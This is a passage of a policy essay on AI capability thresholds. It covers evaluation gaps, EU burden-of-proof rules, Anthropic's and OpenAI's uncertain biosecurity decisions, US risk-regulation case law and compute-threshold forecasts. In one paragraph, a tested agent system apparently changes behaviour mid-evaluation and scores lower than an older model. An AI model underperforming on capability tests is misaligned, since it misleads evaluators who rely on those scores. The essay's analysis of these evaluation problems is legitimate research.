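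In the October 2024 entry of its public log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked this technique or had not prompted the model to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That probably makes each evaluation better, but it gives a model more time to change between evaluations.

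A system's use of tools can also affect its test scores. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests of a system that can browse the web and run code. The system apparently changed while the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing it. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches and calculations, and it scored below o3, an older model, on the questions SecureBio had selected from two biology benchmarks. Anyone relying on those scores alone would have concluded that the newer system was less capable.

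The example shows how much understated abilities could matter, though these cases don't establish how much tests understate them in general. If poor elicitation made the test catch only 50% of dangerous models, it would miss one of the two, and the total loss would be 108.8C, which is worse than restricting all 100 models without testing any. A model that passed would still have a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, so passing would no longer justify leaving it unrestricted.

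### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer has to show otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest this presumption when it notifies the Commission about the model. Its arguments must be well supported and "manifestly" cast doubt on the presumption. The developer can respond to a draft decision before the Commission rejects its case, but its duties continue in the meantime.

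The developer can get the extra duties lifted by convincing the Commission that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This is much easier than proving that a general-purpose model is harmless, because the developer can cite benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished. Once the duties are lifted, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

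The Commission does not exempt developers for having good safeguards. It reasons that the model still poses risks that someone must keep assessing, and it counts the safeguards toward the developer's duty to reduce those risks. This is sensible, because an exempt developer would no longer have to show that its safeguards worked.

Below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to take the initiative. It can designate a model as a systemic risk if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

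Putting the burden on the developer makes sense when C is small, as it is for most testing and reporting duties. C is far larger for an order that takes a model off the market, so such an order should require stronger evidence. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern by making the Secretary of Commerce justify any order to suspend a model.

### Anthropic's undecided test

Companies face the same question when they apply their own policies. Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2 until May 2025, when it first applied the stricter ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.

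Under the policy, a model needed the higher level if it reached the capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. Near the threshold, the burden was therefore on Anthropic to show that a model did not need the extra safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards, although the model had improved somewhat on stand-in tasks for biological weapons. Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold, so it decided to prepare the safeguards for its next most advanced model before finding out whether they were necessary.

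The next model, Claude Opus 4, did better on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold. The tests could therefore rank the models but couldn't show which side of the threshold Opus 4 was on.

The restrictions on users were fairly narrow. Separate AI programs called classifiers checked prompts and answers, at first only for help with biological weapons. Anthropic meant them to stop extended assistance with making a weapon and did not try to block every commonly available fact. Vetted organizations could get exemptions. The company expected the classifiers to add only "moderate" computing costs and later described the overall cost of ASL-3 as "reasonable", but it published no figure for either.

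#### What a laboratory trial found

That summer, researchers ran an experiment that might have settled whether AI gives novices serious help. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether the model would help a beginner with laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the construction of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading AI models without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

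The models may still have helped. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

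Although the trial was large for its type, it was small for the question it was meant to answer. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%.

Computer-based tests gave a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. These results alone would worry a reader far more than the laboratory trial alone.

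#### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described this situation as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing them was not strong evidence of high risk either. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and newer models were available by the time such studies finished.

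A test that gives nearly every model the same result does little to show which ones are dangerous. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. A flagged model still has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Whether to restrict it then depends entirely on what people already believed about the danger and the drawbacks of restriction, and they disagree about both. Anthropic reported a similar difficulty. Its uncertainty was enough to make it protect its own models but gave it only a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

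By September 2026, Anthropic was no longer in doubt about the lower threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

The uncertainty had moved to a higher threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop *new* weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

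Doubt about a threshold therefore led to stricter safeguards in 2025 but not in 2026. Anthropic may have been more confident the second time. Under the formula, another possible reason is that the next safeguards would be much more burdensome. Anthropic had said in February that the protections it once planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. A more burdensome restriction does need stronger evidence. But a company that can't put the next safeguards in place also has a motive to decide that the evidence is too weak, so someone outside the company should check that judgment.

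### How OpenAI handled the same doubt

In July 2025, OpenAI made almost the same decision as Anthropic. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as having reached that level, which it calls High capability in biology, and released it with extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Boaz Barak said that releasing it without them would have been "deeply irresponsible".

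The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. On ten very difficult biology questions that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Biosecurity experts thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but it made mistakes that could set a moderately experienced person back months.

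OpenAI gave a reason that Anthropic had not emphasized, which was that OpenAI's previous models were already close to the threshold and each new one was only slightly better. If the company looked for a large jump between models, it might never find one, even though the small improvements could add up to enough to cross the threshold. This is a good reason to compare each model with a fixed description of the danger, rather than only with its predecessor.

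By contrast, OpenAI settled its later doubt about Astra's cyber abilities in less than four weeks. Cyber testers can see whether an attack on a real browser works, but biologists cannot ethically ask novices to make a weapon. A "cannot rule out" finding may therefore last a few weeks in cybersecurity and a year or more in biology.

### Is this strong precaution again?

Both companies restricted a model because they could not show that it was below the threshold. That is close to strong precaution, although they applied it only to a named capability and only after tests gave them a specific reason for concern. But if every new model does well enough on the tests to raise that concern, the testing condition no longer excludes any model.

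The stronger defense is that the restrictions did little harm. If an unneeded classifier does a thousandth of the harm that a needed one would prevent, it is worth using whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. If the ratio is a tenth, a restriction is worthwhile only above about 9%. An inconclusive test can easily justify the classifier without justifying the more harmful restriction. "Cannot rule out" covers both of these probabilities, so it is not sufficient grounds for every kind of restriction.

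Even a classifier can have serious downsides if it blocks too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. It blocked so broadly because it had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, which was stronger evidence than it had for Opus 4. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifier.

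In August, an update reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. Many people had therefore received weaker answers to harmless questions. Scientists still could not use Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's choice was probably better than delaying the model for everyone, but biologists bore most of the burden.

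The weakest part of Anthropic's 2025 decision was that its restrictions would end only if further testing showed Opus 4 to be below the threshold. Nine months later the company acknowledged that its quick tests could no longer support a strong argument that its models were below it. If nobody can prove a model safe, a restriction that requires such proof before it ends is strong precaution in practice. It was tolerable in this case because users could still use the model, and because a company can make a classifier more precise without proving the model harmless.

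A rule that keeps a model off the market has no such advantage. For such a rule, the FRONTIER Act's requirement of a new finding every 90 days is a sensible safeguard. An inconclusive test might be enough to begin an expensive restriction, but the government would have to learn more to continue it.

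## How does US law decide that a risk is large enough to regulate?

A regulator may have to defend a restriction in court. American judges have reviewed rules about uncertain dangers for about fifty years, and two of their doctrines work as thresholds. The significant-risk doctrine requires an agency to find that a danger is large enough to matter before regulating it. The de minimis doctrine allows an agency to exempt a risk that is too small to matter, even if the wording of the law seems to cover it. None of the main cases involved AI, so the comparisons with AI below are extrapolations.

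### The Benzene case

Benzene is an industrial chemical and an ingredient of gasoline. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, limited it to 10 parts per million (ppm) of air. By 1976 government researchers were convinced that benzene caused leukemia, although the known cases mostly involved much higher exposures. OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm in February 1978.

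OSHA had not found that 10 ppm was dangerous. Its policy was to assume that no level of any carcinogen was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. The statute partly supported this policy by requiring OSHA to ensure "to the extent feasible" that no employee suffered serious harm, even after a lifetime of exposure. The policy was a form of strong precaution, and it placed a burden of proof on industry that industry could not meet. Even industry's witnesses agreed that only a limit of zero would protect every worker with certainty.

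The rule also had a lower threshold for screening, 0.5 ppm, which OSHA called the action level. Between 0.5 ppm and the restricting threshold of 1 ppm, employers had to measure the air every three months and offer medical examinations twice a year, but they did not have to change their plants.

OSHA expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million on first-year operating costs to reduce the benzene exposure of 35,000 workers. Its only direct evidence of leukemia below 10 ppm came from a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers. Three had died of leukemia, compared with an expected 0.2, and none of the three seemed to have been exposed to more than 9 ppm. But they had probably worked with other carcinogens, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. OSHA replied that it could not rule out benzene as the cause.

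In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's lowered limit on workplace benzene exposure by five votes to four. No opinion had a majority, but agencies have since followed Justice John Paul Stevens's. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", because people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before lowering a limit, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the existing limit more likely than not presented a significant risk, and it had not tried to do so.

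Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor to be significant. The second risk is a million times larger than the first, and he left agencies to decide about the risks in between.

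He also allowed OSHA a good deal of caution. The agency did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability, and it could make assumptions that erred toward overprotection if reputable scientists supported them. It could also set a limit of, say, 5 ppm and monitor workers exposed to less than that to learn whether the limit was low enough.

OSHA might have won if it had relied on an estimate that it rejected. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, half the risk in Stevens's gasoline example. Most of these workers breathed far less than the 10 ppm limit, so the risk to someone who spent a career at the limit would have been higher.

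Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that scientists often cannot measure a risk well enough to call it significant, and that workers would bear the danger in the meantime. Stevens answered that OSHA had stopped trying to estimate the risk partly because it thought only absolute safety was acceptable. His criticism of OSHA was fair, but his answer does not help an agency that tries to estimate a risk and can't.

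The Court left open whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, it held that OSHA did not. Once OSHA finds a significant risk, it must reduce the risk as far as is feasible. Under the break-even rule C/(C + H), by contrast, a more expensive restriction always needs stronger evidence.

### What the finding cost

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) lowered the limit to 1 ppm again, effective December 10 of that year. By then the evidence was much better. *Benzene and leukemia*, a 1987 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, measured exposure in ppm-years (one ppm-year is a year at 1 ppm). Workers with fewer than 40 ppm-years died of leukemia at about the normal rate, while the most exposed group died of it at 66 times that rate. A 45-year career at the old limit of 10 ppm adds up to 450 ppm-years, enough to put a worker in the most exposed group.

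OSHA now estimated that exposure to even 1 ppm would kill 10 of every 1,000 workers, according to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016). If the risk was proportional to exposure, exposure at the old limit would have killed about 100 in 1,000, a hundred times the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it did not consider a lower limit feasible.

It therefore took OSHA almost ten years, more than seven of them after the Supreme Court's decision, to get back to the same limit. The agency had been right about benzene before it could prove the risk. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, a study from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, calculated that exposures above 1 ppm during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 additional leukemia deaths. The significant-risk requirement is not responsible for all of these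 deaths, since about 370 workers were breathing more than 10 ppm, which was already illegal, and OSHA might have produced its estimates sooner.

The effect on other chemicals was probably larger. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains that the agency has usually treated one death per 1,000 workers over a career as clearly significant, although it once suggested that a risk near six in a million could count. In 1989 OSHA tried to update its limits all at once, lowering 212 and adding 164, and expected to prevent 683 deaths a year. Although challengers had contested only 23 of the 428 limits, an appeals court threw out the entire rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown in enough detail that each chemical posed a significant risk and that each new limit was feasible. As of 2014, most of OSHA's limits still dated from 1971.

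An AI regulator would have even less time. If it had to make findings this detailed for every model, it would usually finish after the developer had replaced the model.

### Lead in gasoline

Four years before the Benzene decision, a federal appeals court was much more tolerant of incomplete evidence. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon.

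Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in large amounts and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, its source makes no difference, so nobody could isolate the harm done by exhaust. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm from their additives alone.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit ruled by five votes to four that a law about endangerment lets an agency act before any harm occurs. The court pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. It also ruled that the EPA could consider what exhaust fumes added to the lead that people were already getting from other sources.

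An agency can probably act on suggestive evidence under either *Ethyl* or *Benzene*, as long as it weighs the evidence and commits to a conclusion, even though *Ethyl* seems to favor precaution and *Benzene* seems to forbid it. The agencies had justified their rules differently. In *Ethyl*, the EPA had itself interpreted "will endanger" to mean "a significant risk of harm", and it had published a long review of the studies on both sides to explain why lead met that standard. In *Benzene*, OSHA had relied on a policy that made the size of the risk irrelevant.

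The reasoning about combined sources could matter for AI. A developer that excuses its model by pointing to equally dangerous rivals is making much the same argument that the lead manufacturers lost. But the comparison is imperfect because lead from different sources adds up in the body, whereas an attacker with five equally capable models may be hardly better off than an attacker with one.

### Risks too small to count

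The leading de minimis case is *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), on air pollution rules. The D.C. Circuit held that agencies can usually exempt cases where regulation would achieve little or nothing. They cannot use this power to avoid a rule with real benefits just because they think it costs too much, and Congress can remove the power by writing a sufficiently rigid law. In his Benzene opinion, Chief Justice Warren Burger called perfect safety "a chimera" and cited *Alabama Power*.

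The same court applied the idea that year in *Monsanto v. Kennedy*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to allow a type of plastic drink bottle because it contained acrylonitrile, a chemical that might cause cancer. The agency reasoned from the physics of diffusion that some molecules must pass into the drink, even if no instrument could detect them. The court told the FDA to reconsider, because the agency was free to ignore an amount too small to affect anyone's health.

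Congress had been far more rigid about cancer-causing food and color additives. Under the Delaney Clause, which it enacted for food in 1958 and for colors in 1960, the FDA may not approve, in any amount, an additive found to cause cancer in people or animals.

This zero-tolerance rule became stricter without a change in its wording. Chemists learned to detect smaller traces, so more substances counted as additives. Laboratories also tested more chemicals, with more sensitive methods, and found more that caused tumors. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, by former FDA chief counsel Cooper, describes how the agency grew more confident in estimating the size of a risk and basing decisions on the estimate.

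The FDA tried to read a de minimis exception into the clause. It approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in animals. The lifetime risk to a person was one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red, according to Cane's summary of the resulting case, *Public Citizen v. Young*. Both were below the one in a million that the agency considered trivial. By its figures, if all of the roughly 240 million Americans then alive had used the orange dye, the chance of even one extra cancer would have been little more than 1%. Judge Williams nevertheless concluded in 1987, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no such exception.

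In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the same conclusion about pesticides. The EPA had allowed traces of four cancer-causing pesticides in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. Its usual cutoff for negligible risk was also about one in a million.

A pesticide residue that was legal on a raw tomato could be illegal in tomato paste if processing concentrated it. Critics called this inconsistency the Delaney paradox. Congress ended it in 1996 by allowing a cancer risk of up to one in a million from pesticides in both raw and processed food (Turner 2011). The new standard was looser than a total ban on residues in processed food but stricter than the old rules for raw produce. Congress left the Delaney Clause in force for other additives.

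The table compares the risk figures from these cases. The occupational figures are for a working lifetime.

| Risk to one person | Source of the risk or figure | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 19 billion | Orange No. 17 | Illegal |
| 1 in 9 million | Red No. 19 | Illegal |
| 1 in 1 million | Pesticides in food since 1996 | The most that the law allows |
| 6 in 1 million | OSHA's comment on formaldehyde | Possibly significant |
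| 1 in 1,000 | OSHA's usual benchmark | Clearly significant |
| 10 in 1,000 | Benzene at 1 ppm | Legal, because OSHA did not think a lower limit feasible |

The benzene risk that OSHA permits is about 190 million times the risk from the orange dye that the FDA had to ban. This difference comes from the statutes rather than from toxicology. Congress told the FDA to ignore the size of the risk and told OSHA to consider what industry could achieve.

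A zero-tolerance rule for AI would tighten in the same way as the Delaney Clause. Suppose a law restricted any model that gave novices *any* measurable help with making a virus. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to detect a modest benefit from AI. Larger trials could bring more models under the law, even if the models were no more dangerous than before. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this by setting their thresholds at "significant" or "meaningful" help.

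### Could a regulator make this finding about an AI model?

IAPS's *AI relevant regulatory precedents* reports a systematic search for American agencies whose experience might help with regulating advanced AI. The search criteria included the use of risk assessments and work on uncertain phenomena, and the EPA is among the agencies identified. But the significant-risk doctrine suits some uncertain risks better than others. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) warns that requiring numerical estimates may be a problem for climate policy because the economic effects of climate change are hard to quantify.

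AI is an even harder case. Benzene researchers could count deaths, look up old air measurements, and extrapolate from heavy exposures to light ones, but catastrophes caused by AI have no such record. A regulator would have to combine evidence such as tests of what the model can do, trials of how much it helps people, intelligence about how many groups would misuse it, and estimates of the damage. Stevens's allowance for cautious assumptions would help with each of these. The 1992 decision suggests that this allowance is limited, because the court rejected safety factors that OSHA had not justified with evidence. For example, a regulator would need some basis for assuming that 20 groups a year would attempt a cyberattack.

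To meet its burden of proof, OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. It did not have to show that any given worker would probably get cancer. An AI regulator could likewise succeed without showing that a catastrophe was probable. It might be enough to show that a model more likely than not carried a 1% chance of causing one, if the court accepted 1% as significant.

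A government's statement that it "cannot rule out" a risk would probably not be enough by itself to justify regulation. OSHA made almost the same argument about the three leukemia deaths at Dow, and lost. OpenAI could pause work on Astra on that basis because a company does not have to defend caution about its own product in court. A government that ordered the same pause would have had a stronger case once tests had established that Astra met the Critical threshold.

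Congress can also put the burden of proof on the developer. Stevens noted that Congress had done this for pesticides, whose makers must show that their products remain safe. The EU's presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP works in a similar way.

A deeper problem is that OSHA's one-in-a-thousand benchmark applies to the risk to a single worker. Suppose that AI has a 1% chance over the next 45 years of causing a disaster that kills a million of the 340 million people in the United States. Each person's risk is then about 1 in 34,000, which is far below OSHA's benchmark, though about 29 times what the law allows for pesticides in food. But the expected number of deaths is 10,000, and if the disaster happened, a million people would die together. A significant-risk test for AI would therefore need to account for the size of the disaster as well as the risk to each person.

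Rules that only require testing or reporting should be much easier to defend than restrictions. Nobody in the Benzene case challenged the action level, and Stevens accepted that OSHA could monitor workers exposed to less than whatever limit it chose. A compute threshold that triggers only tests would similarly produce the evidence a regulator would need for a restriction.

### Courts after *Loper Bright*

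The judges in *Ethyl* gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger". For 40 years after the 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Fortune (2024) observed that the ruling changed the options for governing fast-moving technologies such as AI. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) reports that Justice Elena Kagan had raised concern about this effect at oral argument.

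Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, so if the FRONTIER Act became law, a court would settle how narrowly to read "imminent". Courts defer more to an agency's scientific judgments. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld an EPA rule on new chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The EPA had chosen to consider exemptions case by case instead of ruling them out, and the court found this reasonable partly because the rule covered chemicals that nobody had developed yet. It quoted a principle from a 2025 Supreme Court case that courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions or decides what counts as "significant". The EPA's rule was fairly lenient, but the principle should also apply to a strict one.

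An agency would have more trouble restricting AI under an old law, because the major questions doctrine requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Brookings' *As technology races forward, the ability to deal with it races* explains that a merely plausible reading of the statute is no longer enough. Sunstein (2024), in *It All Started with Benzene*, traces the modern doctrine to the Benzene case, where Stevens refused to assume that Congress had given OSHA "unprecedented power over American industry" without saying so. Sunstein thinks the case has been good for regulation because it prevents high costs for small benefits. Leske (2026) also traces the doctrine to Benzene but argues that it lets judges make law.

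The FRONTIER Act would clearly authorize the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model, but it could still face an objection that Justice William Rehnquist raised in the Benzene case. He wanted to strike down part of the workplace safety law itself because Congress had left OSHA to choose between protecting lives and protecting industry. An opponent could argue that the FRONTIER Act leaves a similar choice to the Secretary because it sets no minimum probability. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the choice to a judge.

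Congress could expressly let the Secretary decide which probabilities are high enough. Courts would probably defer more to that decision after *Loper Bright*, but the delegation would strengthen Rehnquist's objection. Writing a minimum probability into the law would answer the objection, but the Secretary would have to show that a particular model exceeded that minimum.

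## Should the threshold stay fixed or move with the frontier?

A compute threshold fixed in law becomes outdated in two ways. Developers spend more on training every year, so more models cross it. They also find better methods, so a model needs less compute to reach a given ability, and models just below the threshold become more capable over time.

A fixed threshold stays the same until somebody amends it. An indexed threshold moves with the largest models, for example by covering every new model that uses at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest one so far.

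### How many models would a fixed threshold catch?

At the end of 2023, four known models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By April 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted about 30, two of them above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these totals will grow. The table gives its middle estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
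|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

The forecast has 23 models above 10^25 in 2024, 24 above 10^26 in 2026 and 27 above 10^27 in 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore returns the count to about its level two years earlier, and the count takes about two years to grow back.

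To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning estimated that the compute devoted to AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical trend (6.3-fold). They admit that the weights are subjective. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of all training compute.

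The method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its intervals, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted it to data from those years. Its estimate for the end of 2024 is better evidence, because they left that year's data out of the fit, apart from the size of the largest model. The estimate differed from Epoch's count of 24 by no more than one.

The number of models the EU regulates could be lower, because models available only in China are outside its law and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose AI. It could also be higher, because companies that modify someone else's large model might come under the law too.

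An indexed threshold would give regulators a much steadier workload. Kumar and Manning imagine a regulator that notes the size of the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers any new model at least a tenth as large. By their middle estimates, this would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, or six to eight if the cutoff were about a third of the largest model's size.

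The total of 165 includes every model since 2023, so it isn't comparable with these yearly figures. The fair comparison for 2028 is between about 48 new models above 10^25 and about 15 near the frontier. That is still a threefold difference, and it would matter even more to a regulator that also had to supervise older models.

### What better methods do to the number

The forecast counts models by size and doesn't measure what they can do. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe several ways developers have been getting more ability out of less compute. In a "mixture of experts" model, each piece of text passes through only some parts of the model, so training takes fewer operations. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Google DeepMind's Griffin design performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth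 as much text, which means less than a sixth of the compute for models of the same size.

Suppose that such improvements cut the compute needed for any given ability by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after about 2.1 years. The threefold rate is an assumption, but it is close to the estimates mentioned earlier, in which better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 2.5-fold a year, and the same tenfold drop would take about two and a half years.

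Suppose also that the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP today and grows fivefold a year, the top of the range Kumar and Manning cite for the past decade. The table follows a dangerous ability that initially takes 10^26 FLOP to reach, and compares fixed thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP with an indexed threshold set at a tenth of the largest run.

| Years from now | Least compute that gives the ability | Indexed threshold | Which thresholds catch the cheapest model with the ability |
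|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | All three |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | Only the fixed one at 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | Only the fixed one at 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^28 | None |

The indexed threshold does worst. After two years it is about 225 times the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so a company could train one without having to tell anyone.

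But the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations also misses this ability within the first year. As methods improve, each operation achieves more, so the same number of operations can produce a more dangerous model. To keep catching this ability, a compute threshold would have to *fall* by two thirds every year, and it would then catch even more models than Kumar and Manning forecast.

The lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, works for two years because it starts out ten times stricter than necessary, but this also produces false positives. In the first year, every model between 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP must be tested even though none has the ability, and the number of such models grows as developers spend more. This objection weakens by the end of the second year, because nearly any efficiently trained general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP might then have the ability, even if it is far smaller than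 the leading models.

### Is a model dangerous because of what it can do or because it is new?

Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier.

The case for a fixed threshold is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of what other models can do. A model that can guide an amateur through making a virus can still do so after a competitor releases a larger one. Fixed thresholds are also more predictable. A developer can calculate before training whether its model will cross 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold is indexed to the frontier, the developer also needs to know how much compute its rivals have used, which they may prefer to keep secret. And a company that trained a model with ten times the compute of any other would raise an indexed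 threshold tenfold for everyone, and could be the only company still covered.

The case for moving the threshold with the frontier begins with Heim and Koessler's point that the largest new models may have dangerous abilities nobody has seen before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10^26 FLOP as a threshold meant to rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The companies that train those systems can also best afford the scrutiny. Belfield acknowledges that he is assuming more compute will keep producing better models, and says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly.

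Supporters of indexing can also argue that society adapts to older abilities. When a model first learns to find a certain kind of software flaw, attackers may have a large advantage. If defenders can use the same model to find and fix those flaws, a cheaper model with the same skill will be much less dangerous when it arrives a year or two later.

An indexed threshold gives them about ten months from when an ability first appears in the largest model until a developer could train a model with that ability and stay under the threshold. The threshold starts at a tenth of the largest model's compute. Under the same assumptions, it rises fivefold a year while the compute the ability requires falls threefold, so the ratio between the two shrinks by a factor of 15 a year. A fixed threshold set at the same level on the same day would have lasted 2.1 years. Under slower assumptions, such as fourfold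 annual growth in compute and 2.5-fold annual gains in efficiency, the indexed threshold would last a year.

Ten months may be enough to patch a web browser, but probably not to update every hospital computer that runs an old version of it. It is far too little time to build defenses against biological weapons. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of policy proposals from June, notes that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build and can't be set up during a crisis. The adaptation argument is therefore strong for some cyber abilities but weak for biological weapons. A wider band would help a little. If the indexed threshold were a hundredth of the largest run instead of a tenth, the ability would stay above it for about 20 months.

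Indexing the threshold to the frontier is a sensible way to look for dangers nobody has identified, because those are most likely to turn up first in the newest models. But indexing is a bad way to decide who must guard against a danger once testers have found it.

### Combining the two

Some proposals keep the level of danger fixed and let the compute figure move. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10^26 FLOP. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it also covered any smaller model that its developer should expect to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model would have in 2024. This second condition accounted for better algorithms, so in the worked example it would still cover the dangerous model in the third year, when training it takes only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. As with effective compute, somebody has to choose the tests for comparing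 models, but under this condition the developer would also have to predict the result before training.

A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, defined its tiers by danger and used compute as a provisional guide, which regulators could later change without redefining the tiers. As Mowshowitz quotes it in *RTFB*, the bill defined a "medium-concern" system as one with a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks. This "initially" meant any system that used at least 10^24 FLOP in its final training run and did not belong in a higher tier.

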